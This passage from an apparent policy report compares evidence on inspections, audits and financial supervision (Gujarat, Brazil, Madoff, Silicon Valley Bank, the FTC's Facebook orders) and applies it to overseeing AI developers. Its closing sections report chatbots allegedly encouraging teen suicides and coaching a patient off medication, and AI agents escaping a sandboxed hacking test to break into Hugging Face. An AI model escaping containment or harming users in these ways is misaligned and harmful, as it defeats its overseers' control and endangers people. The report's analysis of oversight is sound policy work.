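In the same period, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the board's inspection rate for one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018).

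Duflo and colleagues attributed the small effect of the extra visits to poor targeting. The board's officials already concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the worst might receive ten. The researchers used a statistical model fitted to the experiment to estimate that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from simulations, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits achieved little.

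Random visits worked better in California than in Gujarat, probably in part because Cal/OSHA chose sites at random within dangerous industries, where inspectors could expect to find something worth fixing at most sites. In Gujarat, random visits often led to plants whose violations were too small for the board to punish severely. The studies also measured different outcomes. The California study measured injuries, which can fall without bringing a firm into compliance with the law, while the Gujarat study measured compliance.

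The Gujarat result supports the National Audit Office's advice that Britain's Public Guardianship Office should scrutinise its riskiest cases more closely. It is also evidence against requiring inspectors to treat every firm identically to prevent favouritism. But inspectors need good information to use discretion well, and the researchers found that the board knew little about how much each plant polluted. Honest audits could supply some of that information. A few random inspections would also help, because an office that looks only where it expects trouble can't discover problems elsewhere.

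### Audits with prosecutors behind them

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. The audits cover municipalities of up to 500,000 people. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors from the comptroller-general's office spend a week or two in each one, reading accounts and checking that the schools and clinics listed in the records exist. In one municipality, they found that a school had gone a year without the lunches the government had paid for. The office publishes its reports and sends them to prosecutors, the police and the local courts.

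The office can measure corruption only in the towns it audits. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) therefore used towns that the lottery had picked more than once. In each round of audits from 2006 to 2013, they compared towns that had been audited before with towns facing their first audit, a difference due only to the lottery. The first group had 222 audits and the second had 881.

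Towns with a previous audit had about 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption. Avis and colleagues valued this reduction at 355,000 reais a year for the average town, out of 15 million in federal transfers. They found no shift between types of fraud, and auditors did not find less when they returned to the same areas of spending. Both findings count against the possibility that mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better.

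Other towns improved as well, which is direct evidence of general deterrence. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in towns with a local AM radio station and by about 10 per cent in towns with local television. In towns without local media, audits of neighbouring towns had no effect. An inspectorate that keeps all its findings confidential may therefore lose much of its effect on other firms.

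Prosecution seems to explain a large part of the result. An earlier audit raised the chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20 per cent, or roughly 30 cases on top of 140. The increase was concentrated in towns with a court district. Audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly kept forms or poorly stored food, and mismanagement did not make legal action more likely. Mayors appear to have changed only the conduct that could get them convicted, although it may also be harder to stop being disorganised than to stop stealing.

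The researchers also built a model to separate the threat of legal penalties from the threat of losing an election. It attributed 72 per cent of the fall in corruption to the legal threat, 28 per cent to the electoral threat and almost nothing to voters replacing corrupt mayors. The 72 per cent probably overstates the role of prosecutors, because the model's legal category also includes other costs, such as a damaged reputation. A simpler test also suggested that the legal threat mattered more. Audits had no clearly weaker effect on second-term mayors, who cannot stand again, than on first-term mayors, though the estimates were imprecise.

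In the model's simulations, raising legal penalties by 10 per cent reduced corruption by nearly 10 per cent. Doubling the chance of an audit reduced it by 9 per cent among second-term mayors and 15 per cent among first-term ones. Avis and colleagues caution that the audit figures depend on their assumptions about how mayors learn. Taken at face value, the simulations suggest that a government with too few auditors can gain a lot from better courts.

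Related trials summarised by Avis and colleagues show that the prospect of an audit can change behaviour. In 2009 Brazil's comptroller-general told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about a fifth. In Indonesian villages, 24 per cent of reported spending on a building programme was missing, and the certainty of an audit reduced this by 8 percentage points. But the effect can fade. In Puerto Rico, audits published just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but it had risen again by later rounds. Politicians there could anticipate the audits, unlike mayors in Brazil.

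The skipped biological-weapons test described at the start could easily be the result of mismanagement rather than deceit. Brazil's results give little reason to expect auditing and prosecution to prevent such lapses. California's results are more encouraging, but they come from inspections by Cal/OSHA, whose inspectors could order a firm to correct what they found.

### A handful of very large firms

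Of these findings, the Gujarat result on who picks the auditor should carry over best to AI. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor has the same power over it as the textile plants had over theirs. One difference is that auditors in a small market may have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this, but note that even in very concentrated American markets, concern for reputation has not kept reporting reliably honest without a regulator.

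Gujarat's new system would be harder to copy for AI developers. Gujarat had dozens of auditing firms that could sample a chimney's emissions. If only three firms could audit a leading AI developer, choosing among them at random would offer limited protection, particularly if each hoped to sell the developer other services. A new auditor would also need months to understand the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments of more than a year where learning a client's accounts is expensive, but a longer appointment also gives the auditor more time to grow sympathetic to the client.

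An inspectorate with five developers to watch can visit them all, so the finding about targeting matters less for choosing between developers than for choosing what to inspect within each one, which may have dozens of models and thousands of test results. Weak penalties would also be a problem. Gujarat's plants responded when an honest report could get their electricity cut off, while a developer that fails an honest audit in California risks only a fine it can easily afford.

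The effect sizes in these experiments do not transfer to AI developers. Injuries and petty fraud are common enough for researchers to detect an 8 or 9 per cent fall across hundreds of firms or towns. Nobody could measure a similar fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe, and there are too few developers to divide into treatment and control groups.

A regulator could instead choose tests at random to be repeated. Suppose a developer reports 200 results in a year, and independent engineers repeat a random 20 per cent of the tests on the same saved versions of the models. If the developer falsified ten results, the engineers would have about a 90 per cent chance of repeating at least one of those tests. If it falsified only one, the chance would be 20 per cent. Because random checks would probably miss a single false result, the engineers should always repeat the tests where a false result would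 be most dangerous.

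## Statistical studies of supervised firms and inquiries into failed supervision

Inspectors can choose factories to visit at random, but no government would choose at random which banks to leave unsupervised. Economists instead study the effects of weaker supervision using events that change how closely officials watch a firm for reasons unrelated to its conduct, such as an office move or a change in a legal threshold. This evidence is less reliable than a randomised trial's, because the firms being compared may differ in other ways, but it covers larger firms and larger losses. Most of it comes from American finance.

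### An office moves to Dallas

In the early 1980s, two sets of officials oversaw America's savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans. Examiners checked the books for technical violations and had no authority to ask for corrections. Supervisors, who worked for twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks, read the examiners' reports, judged the quality of the loans and the managers, and pressed boards of directors to fix problems.

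In September 1983 the regional bank for Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. It offered its staff little help with relocating, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they split almost 500 associations spread over 550,000 square miles. Normal oversight did not return for about two years.

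Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered associations in this region with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same federal rules. Before the move, risky property investments, such as loans for offices and land development, had followed parallel trends in the two groups. By the end of 1985, these investments' share of assets had risen about 7 percentage points more in the region that lost its supervisors. Associations there also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. Their reported capital cushion against losses was slightly thicker than before, but only because they had added items such as goodwill. Without those items, it was thinner.

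At the start of 1986 the other regions lent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week round of examinations, and the build-up of risk stopped. Staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department, largely because of what the visitors found.

Kandrac and Schlusche got nearly the same result when they left out Texas, where an oil and property boom might otherwise have explained it. They also found that risk rose more in Arkansas than in Missouri, which was in another region and depended just as little on oil. Similar commercial banks in the affected region answered to other supervisors and showed no such change.

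Kandrac and Schlusche attributed about 24 additional failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the government's insurance fund. This estimate is less reliable than the lending figures, because it assumes that risky assets led to failure in this region at the same rate as elsewhere. The setting was also unusually dangerous. Congress had just allowed the associations to make unfamiliar loans, and deposit insurance meant that their owners kept the profits while the government bore much of the losses. AI developers are in a similar position, because they would be unable to pay the damages from a catastrophe.

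The number of examinations per association fell by only 28 per cent, although many were cut from several days to less than one. The region had lost a much larger share of the officials who could act on the examiners' findings. An AI office that collected every compliance report but employed few people able to judge them might get similar results.

### More supervision and stricter supervision

Governments must often decide whether to pay for more supervision, but few have to choose between normal supervision and almost none. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through twelve districts, and staff in each district spend extra time on its largest banks. A medium-sized bank therefore gets more attention in a district of small banks than in a district of much larger ones.

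Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used records of supervisors' hours to confirm this pattern and matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The share of loans in serious arrears was roughly 15 to 25 per cent lower at the top-ranked banks. Their earnings were steadier, and the reduction in risk was greatest during downturns. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly, which counts against the fear that close supervision must hold back useful business.

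But being the biggest bank in a district may bring other advantages, such as weaker competition. Hirtle and colleagues tried to adjust for such advantages but could not rule out their influence. They also could not tell which of the supervisors' activities had an effect.

Supervisors also differ in how strict they are. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners took turns at many state-chartered banks, usually changing over every 12 or 18 months. Because the schedule determined which examiners came, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, could compare how each group rated the same bank between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who then partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, which leave the most room for judgment. Some banks also tidied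 up their accounts as a federal visit approached.

Bank failures were more common in states with more lenient examiners. Leniency may not have caused them, because a weak local economy can both ruin banks and make officials reluctant to be harsh. Local unemployment best explained state leniency. State agencies were also more lenient where they lacked money and skilled staff.

The results may also not apply to very large banks or banks in trouble, because most banks in the sample were small and only those with one of the two best ratings could enter the rotation. State officials complained of bias because two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks, and the officials' association, CSBS (2012), wrote to the researchers about an early draft. But a study of the same banks under alternating examiners is hard to dismiss on those grounds alone. California's officials may be similarly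 reluctant to be strict with AI developers that provide the state with jobs and tax revenue.

### Advisers who changed regulators

Investment advisers in the United States are fiduciaries, like trustees and guardians. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress moved advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million from the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to state regulators, to free the SEC to watch hedge funds. The change took effect in January 2012 and did not alter the advisers' legal duties.

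Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared complaints about these advisers with complaints about advisers who stayed with the SEC. The yearly complaint rate rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more among those who moved, or 30 to 40 per cent of the average rate. An earlier draft, *Investment Adviser Regulatory Jurisdiction and Reported Misconduct* (2017), put the increase at 60 per cent.

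Complaints rose most where state regulators had the fewest resources and among advisers located far from the regulator's office. State regulators also followed up on complaints less often. These findings suggest that complaints did not rise because state regulators were better at encouraging clients to come forward. Most of the increase came from advisers whose clients were mainly less wealthy and probably less experienced. If alert clients had noticed the weaker oversight and started watching their advisers more closely, the increase should have been concentrated among sophisticated investors.

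The size of the effect is uncertain. The reform reduced the SEC's workload, so the agency may have supervised its remaining advisers more closely than before. Their improvement could account for part of the gap.

Throughout this period, clients could still complain online for free, and the same arbitration forums decided their claims. Yet advisers' conduct apparently worsened when routine oversight weakened. If complaints and arbitration had been enough to keep advisers honest, changing the supervisor should have made little difference.

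### What one fine does to other firms

The best evidence for individual enforcement concerns general deterrence, which matters most to a prosecutor who can bring only a few cases.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their water pollution every month. Regulators imposed only 24 fines in that time, averaging $48,000. In the year after a fine, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds, and other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. In the second year, the effect on other mills was less than half as large.

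Formal notices and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect on violations. An additional inspection reduced violations, but much less than an additional fine did. Shimshack and Ward concluded that a fine works mainly by changing what managers believe about the regulator. In terms of Becker's deterrence condition, managers who see a neighbouring mill fined raise their estimate of the chance of a penalty. The size of the fine mattered less, since a fine 1 per cent larger reduced violations by only about 0.11 per cent.

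By the same logic, even a small early fine against one AI developer could influence the others. But a mill probably gained little by exceeding its limit for a month, whereas a developer might save more by skipping a test than California could fine it.

The study also covers only 24 fines, imposed by eight of the 23 regulatory jurisdictions. To test whether mills responded to a neighbour's fine by falsifying their reports, Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present. They found no sign that they did. The mills had stronger reasons to be truthful than the auditors in Gujarat, because employees who lied could go to prison and regulators had to inspect every large mill at least once a year. The study therefore measures the effect of fines only where an inspectorate already exists.

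Publicity can spread the effect of a single case in a similar way. In 2009 the federal safety regulator OSHA standardised a policy of issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. In a typical case that year, OSHA inspected a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, in January and fined it $73,275 in April, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

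Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used OSHA's cutoff for publicising fines as a natural experiment, since a workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000. When OSHA issued a press release, violations fell by 73 per cent at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, and serious accidents fell too. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the improvement from one press release. His 2017 draft had put the number at 40 or more, so the exact number should not carry much weight.

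Researchers can count violations only at workplaces that OSHA inspects. Johnson explains in an appendix that a press release might change which workplaces get inspected and so distort the comparison. The fall in serious accidents is more reliable evidence because it does not depend on an inspector finding violations.

The improvement occurred only in areas with strong unions. Johnson attributes this to workers using the publicity to demand safer conditions, and to employers acting early to avoid such demands. AI researchers are seldom in unions, but developers compete fiercely to hire them, so they may have similar leverage if they care about a published violation, as may large corporate customers. But employees and customers could hardly respond to a violation that nobody had found.

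Every OSHA press release followed an inspection. Many of those inspections would have followed a complaint or an accident, as in case-by-case enforcement, but inspectors still had to establish what was wrong. Johnson's result therefore supports publishing what inspectors find, but it does not show that publicity could replace inspectors.

### Madoff's missing trades

Averages across hundreds of firms can hide huge individual mistakes. In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York broker, confessed that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC had received warnings about him since 1992.

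The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) traced what had happened to those warnings. The inspector general concluded that the agency had received "more than ample information" to justify a thorough inquiry (quoted in beSpacific's *Executive Summary, Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's*, 2009). The SEC had received six detailed complaints and conducted three examinations and two investigations.

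The first complaint, in 1992, concerned two accountants who were promising investors safe, high returns. SEC lawyers suspected the accountants of running a Ponzi scheme and discovered that Madoff was managing the money. They made the accountants repay their investors. Madoff returned the funds for the repayment, but the lawyers never checked where he had got the cash.

In 2003 a hedge fund manager told the SEC that Madoff could not be trading as he claimed, because the options market was too small for his strategy. Examiners in Washington looked instead for front-running, the practice of trading ahead of customers' orders, which they understood better. They drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for independent trading records but did not send it. In 2005 the New York office began its own examination without knowing about Washington's, which it learned of from Madoff. Its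 examiners requested records from a bank that supposedly handled some of his trades. The bank replied that there had been no activity in the account during the period in question, and the examiners did not follow up.

Later that year Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, sent the SEC a long memorandum arguing that Madoff was probably running the world's largest Ponzi scheme. Enforcement lawyers questioned Madoff under oath in May 2006. He gave them his account number at the clearing house that recorded who owned which shares, and later said he had expected them to catch him within days. They never checked the account, which would have shown less than $25 million of the relevant shares when he claimed to hold billions for his clients.

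Like Scotland's Accountant of Court, the SEC had ample legal power to obtain independent records, but its staff mostly checked Madoff's answers against documents that Madoff supplied.

The case counts against both standing inspection and case-by-case enforcement. The examiners failed to find the fraud, and so did enforcement lawyers who were investigating a specific accusation. Outsiders had raised the alarm repeatedly, and Markopolos had done much of the analysis, but a complaint is of little use to an agency if nobody there can tell whether it is true.

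### Thirty-one open findings

Silicon Valley Bank's examiners saw much of what was wrong. The bank's customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, and its assets tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

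That April, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of how the Federal Reserve had supervised the bank. Because the bank had grown quickly, the Federal Reserve had moved it in 2021 to a team that oversaw larger banks. The new team inherited ratings that made the bank look well managed. By November the team had issued six formal findings about how the bank would obtain cash in a crisis. In 2022 it found serious weaknesses in board oversight and risk management, and in August it lowered the bank's rating.

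The team then began preparing a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement in which a bank promises to correct its faults, but had not finished it when the bank failed about seven months later. Examiners were even slower to act on interest-rate risk. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 they noticed problems with how the bank measured this risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They were planning another downgrade when the bank collapsed. The bank then had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers.

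Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. Staff told the reviewers that a change in policy under earlier leaders had put them under pressure to reduce burdens on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Congress and the Federal Reserve had also relaxed the rules for banks of this size.

The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own failure, and Barr had reason to emphasise decisions made before he took office in 2022. Michelle Bowman, another member of its board, called for an independent review. But the Government Accountability Office, which had played no part in the supervision, also found that the Federal Reserve had been slow to escalate.

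If the team had issued a public order in late 2021, the bank would have had more than a year to raise money and sell bonds, probably at a much smaller loss. But a public order can frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, so supervisors have a good reason to start with private requests. AI developers have no depositors, so an AI supervisor would have less excuse for keeping a serious fault secret.

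### Capture and other causes of failure

People often blame such failures on capture. Agarwal and colleagues trace the idea to the economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman, who argued in the 1970s that regulation often serves the industry it is supposed to control. Officials may hope for jobs with the firms they oversee, depend on those firms for information, or answer to politicians whom the firms have lobbied. They may also come to share the firms' outlook without gaining anything from it.

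A regulator that does nothing while a firm misbehaves is not necessarily captured. It may lack skill, move too slowly or have too little legal power. The causes leave different evidence and need different remedies:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Officials are lenient to firms that hire, befriend or lobby them | Limits on job moves, published findings, outside review |
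| Lack of skill | Officials had the evidence and misread it | Better pay, specialist staff |
| Slow escalation | Officials recorded the fault long before acting | Deadlines after which a stronger response is automatic |
| Weak powers | Officials demanded a change and the firm could lawfully refuse | New legislation |

Lack of skill explains most of the Madoff failure. The SEC Office of Inspector General found no evidence that financial or other improper connections, including a former assistant director's romance with Madoff's niece, had influenced the staff who examined or investigated him. Some staff seem to have been too impressed by Madoff's standing in the industry, which is close to regulatory capture, but an equally impressed expert might still have asked the clearing house for its records.

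Slow escalation fits Silicon Valley Bank better, though capture is possible there too. The bank's chief executive had lobbied for lighter rules and sat on the board of the San Francisco Federal Reserve Bank, whose staff examined his bank. Directors of regional Reserve Banks have no say in supervision, and nobody has shown that the examiners favoured the bank. But if lobbying helped produce the policy that made the examiners cautious, the industry could have weakened supervision without influencing any of them.

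Weak powers were not the main problem in either case, since the SEC could demand records and the Federal Reserve could impose fines or restrict a bank's growth. An AI inspectorate with only California's fines would have weaker powers, and might fail even if its staff were expert, quick and independent.

The statistical evidence on capture is mixed. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between lenient and strict states. By 2013 they had found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because of corruption, including the prospect of jobs in banking. Concern for the local economy and a shortage of resources explained more of the leniency. Concern for local jobs can still make a regulator serve an industry's interests, so whether this finding rules out capture depends on how broadly one defines capture.

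The remedies can also conflict. Many of the people who understand the most capable AI models work for the companies that build them. A strict ban on hiring from developers, or on examiners leaving to join them, would protect an inspectorate from capture but could leave it with examiners as easily misled as those who examined Madoff's firm. Higher salaries for examiners would help with both problems and would cost little compared with developers' budgets.

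### Failures that never happened

Defenders of supervision reply that the public sees only its failures. Officials publish a report on what examiners missed when a bank collapses, but there is usually nothing to report when an examiner persuades a bank to drop a reckless plan. In *How Does Supervision Affect Banks?* (2016), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, Hirtle and colleagues note that much of this work happens behind the scenes and is hard for outsiders to measure.

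This is true, but on its own it could be used to excuse any supervisor, however poor. The natural experiments are more useful because they let researchers estimate how many failures supervision prevented. Kandrac and Schlusche calculate that losing the supervisors raised an association's chance of failure by about 5 percentage points. In the other regions, where supervision continued, about 26 per cent of associations failed. Normal supervision would therefore have saved taxpayers billions, but it would have prevented only roughly one in six of the failures expected without it.

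Official inquiries, by contrast, can show exactly where a chain of decisions broke, but they examine only cases that ended badly. Other banks may have had just as many open findings, received letters that gave them just as much time to fix the problems, and recovered. Without knowing how many did, we cannot say whether the Federal Reserve's usual approach was a bad policy or a reasonable one that failed at a bank where failure was especially damaging.

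The studies also measure common problems, such as bad loans and client complaints, and a supervisor that reduces these may still miss a rare and determined fraudster. They do not measure the harm a bad examination can do. When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined his business, which reassured some of them. An AI developer could likewise use a shallow inspection to reassure customers, insurers or a jury, unless the inspectorate published what it had and had not checked.

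## The record of lawsuits and agency actions against technology and AI companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, generally cannot fine a company the first time it deceives its customers. It can sue, but most companies settle by accepting an order that sets rules for their future conduct. If they break the order, the FTC can seek a fine for each breach. One successful case can therefore give the agency years of oversight of a firm it had no routine authority to inspect. That oversight can still miss a lot, as the FTC's dealings with Facebook show.

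### Facebook's first order

In its first case against Facebook, the FTC charged the company with eight privacy-related violations, including deceptive claims about how far users could control their personal data. Facebook settled in 2011 without paying a fine, and the order took effect in August 2012. It required Facebook, for 20 years, to tell the truth about its privacy practices, maintain a privacy programme, and have an outside assessor report on the programme every two years. From then on, the FTC could act against Facebook by proving that it had broken a term of the order, without having to prove that it had broken a general law against deception.

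An order that requires an assessor is close to an inspectorate for one firm. But an order covers only a firm that the agency has already caught, and its terms mostly address that offence. A competitor that was equally careless but not under an order had no assessor.

### The assessments and Cambridge Analytica

Between 2014 and 2016, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica collected the personal data of as many as 87 million Facebook users, according to *FOIA Cases* by the privacy group EPIC. Most of these users were affected because a friend had installed a personality quiz that also collected data about the friends of everyone who took it. Nextgov's *FTC's Facebook Audit Didn't Catch Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) reported that Facebook learned in 2015 that the quiz's developer had sold the data. Facebook did not notify the users until 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica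 employee had gone to the newspapers.

The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme for the two years to February 2017, the period in which Facebook learned of the sale. PwC concluded that the privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". This finding became public when EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy of the assessment, which leaves unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale.

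Several features of the assessments made this result likely. Facebook chose and paid its assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, much as Gujarat's factories had hired their own pollution auditors. The assessor also relied heavily on Facebook's description of itself. Its report included a formal assertion by Facebook's managers and a summary of the assessor's interviews (PwC 2018). An assessor can confirm that every control on the managers' list works and still overlook a missing one, such as a check on what outside developers do with data after downloading it. Anyone who audits an AI developer against a framework the developer wrote will face the same difficulty.

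PwC also gave a general opinion of Facebook's privacy programme rather than a list of incidents. If the order had required Facebook to report every misuse of data it knew about, the company could have hidden the Cambridge Analytica sale only by filing a false report. Hardly anyone outside the FTC could judge the assessments, and EPIC had to file a freedom-of-information request to get even the redacted version.

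PwC's next report did find fault with Facebook, including with its mandatory privacy training for employees, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then the FTC had been investigating the company for more than a year and the scandal was known around the world, so the report is poor evidence that the assessments had become better at discovering problems.

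### The $5 billion settlement

The FTC confirmed its new investigation in March 2018 and announced the outcome on 24 July 2019. It alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order by deceiving users about their ability to control their privacy (FTC 2019). Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue. That was almost 20 times the largest previous data-security penalty anywhere, according to *Facebook Slammed with $5 Billion Fine for Privacy Fails* (Tom's Guide).

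Facebook also accepted a much stricter order. It had to create an independent privacy committee on its board and review new products for privacy risks. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance personally, according to the law-news site JD Supra. The assessor had to do its own fact-finding and testing, and could not rely primarily on managers' assertions. The FTC had evidently recognised what was wrong with the earlier assessments. In 2023 it alleged that Facebook had broken the new order too, partly because the new assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme. This time an assessor had reported a problem before a newspaper did. Facebook's parent company disputed the allegation.

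It is hard to say how much Facebook's $5 billion fine deterred anyone. The company's share price rose when newspapers reported the expected amount, which critics took as proof that the fine was too small. However, Facebook had already told investors to expect a fine of up to $5 billion, and the rise may only have reflected relief that the dispute was ending.

Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *In re Facebook, Inc*, defended the settlement on behalf of the FTC's majority because they thought it far exceeded what the agency could have expected to win after years of litigation. The other two commissioners dissented. In return for a quick result, the FTC agreed to resolve any allegations that Facebook or its officers had violated the earlier order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* (2019). No court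 decided whether Facebook had done what the FTC alleged. The penalty went to the Treasury, so users had to seek compensation through a separate class action, which the company settled for $725 million.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Private plaintiffs brought the first prominent cases about serious injuries from AI. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that the company had built in too few safeguards and had not responded adequately when her son wrote about harming himself.

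In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reported that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four similar cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The defendants did not announce the terms.

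The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and supplied information about methods. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the death at least partly to his "misuse" of the chatbot, according to the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Raines were still in litigation in August 2026 (CBS News, *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*).

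Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their products long before any court could have ordered them to. In autumn 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine suit, and says it has since trained ChatGPT to de-escalate conversations about self-harm and withhold dangerous details. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason. California was passing laws on chatbots at the time, and 45 attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies in August 2025 about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. But the suits publicized victims' names and quotations from the chats, which would have made it harder for the companies to wait.

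The changes still left some users at risk. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine case, gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication. OpenAI withdrew the model from its consumer app the day after her death, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. By then, GPT-4o had been on sale for ten months since Adam Raine's death, and no court had considered whether it was safe. The parents' allegations are unproven, and an official with the power to recall a model might not have acted sooner.

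Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Economists who worry about judgment-proof firms usually have in mind catastrophes that would ruin even a very large company, but a start-up once worth a billion dollars can run out of money much sooner. Garcia had also sued Google, which could pay, but a family that can sue only a bankrupt start-up has to claim alongside its other creditors.

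### Federal and state agencies

The FTC's early cases against AI companies were mostly about false or deceptive claims. DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, paid $193,000 to settle FTC allegations that it had never tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer. The agency also ordered Rytr to stop selling an AI tool that could write fake customer reviews, but cancelled that order in December 2025 under new leadership. Oversight by court or agency order can be set to last for decades but end early when the government changes.

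The FTC has also demanded information from companies it has not accused of anything. In September 2025 it required seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots. This is closer to supervision than to a lawsuit, although the agency does not have to repeat it. A year later, news outlets were reporting that the FTC would probably escalate a probe into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

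In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of ignoring safety warnings and selling a product they knew was harmful. Florida wants civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reported that the ten-count complaint seeks up to $10,000 per violation. By November, at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT.

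California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, at first preferred to negotiate. State attorneys general oversee charities, and OpenAI had begun as one, so it needed Bonta to accept its plan to restructure. In October 2025 he agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI promised to use its charitable assets properly, prioritise safety and stay in California (MLex, *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization*, 2025). He obtained these useful promises without a trial. The promise to stay benefits the state's economy rather than anybody's safety, and an official who bargains for both may have to trade one against the other.

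### California's frontier AI law in practice

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI learned what its agents had done only from that announcement, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, and said publicly five days later that the agents were its own.

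Bonta opened a formal investigation, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. He alleges that the hack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

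The reported claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, both much older than SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor the Associated Press mentioned SB 53 in covering the suit. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state had earlier said that the hack did not meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident. OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

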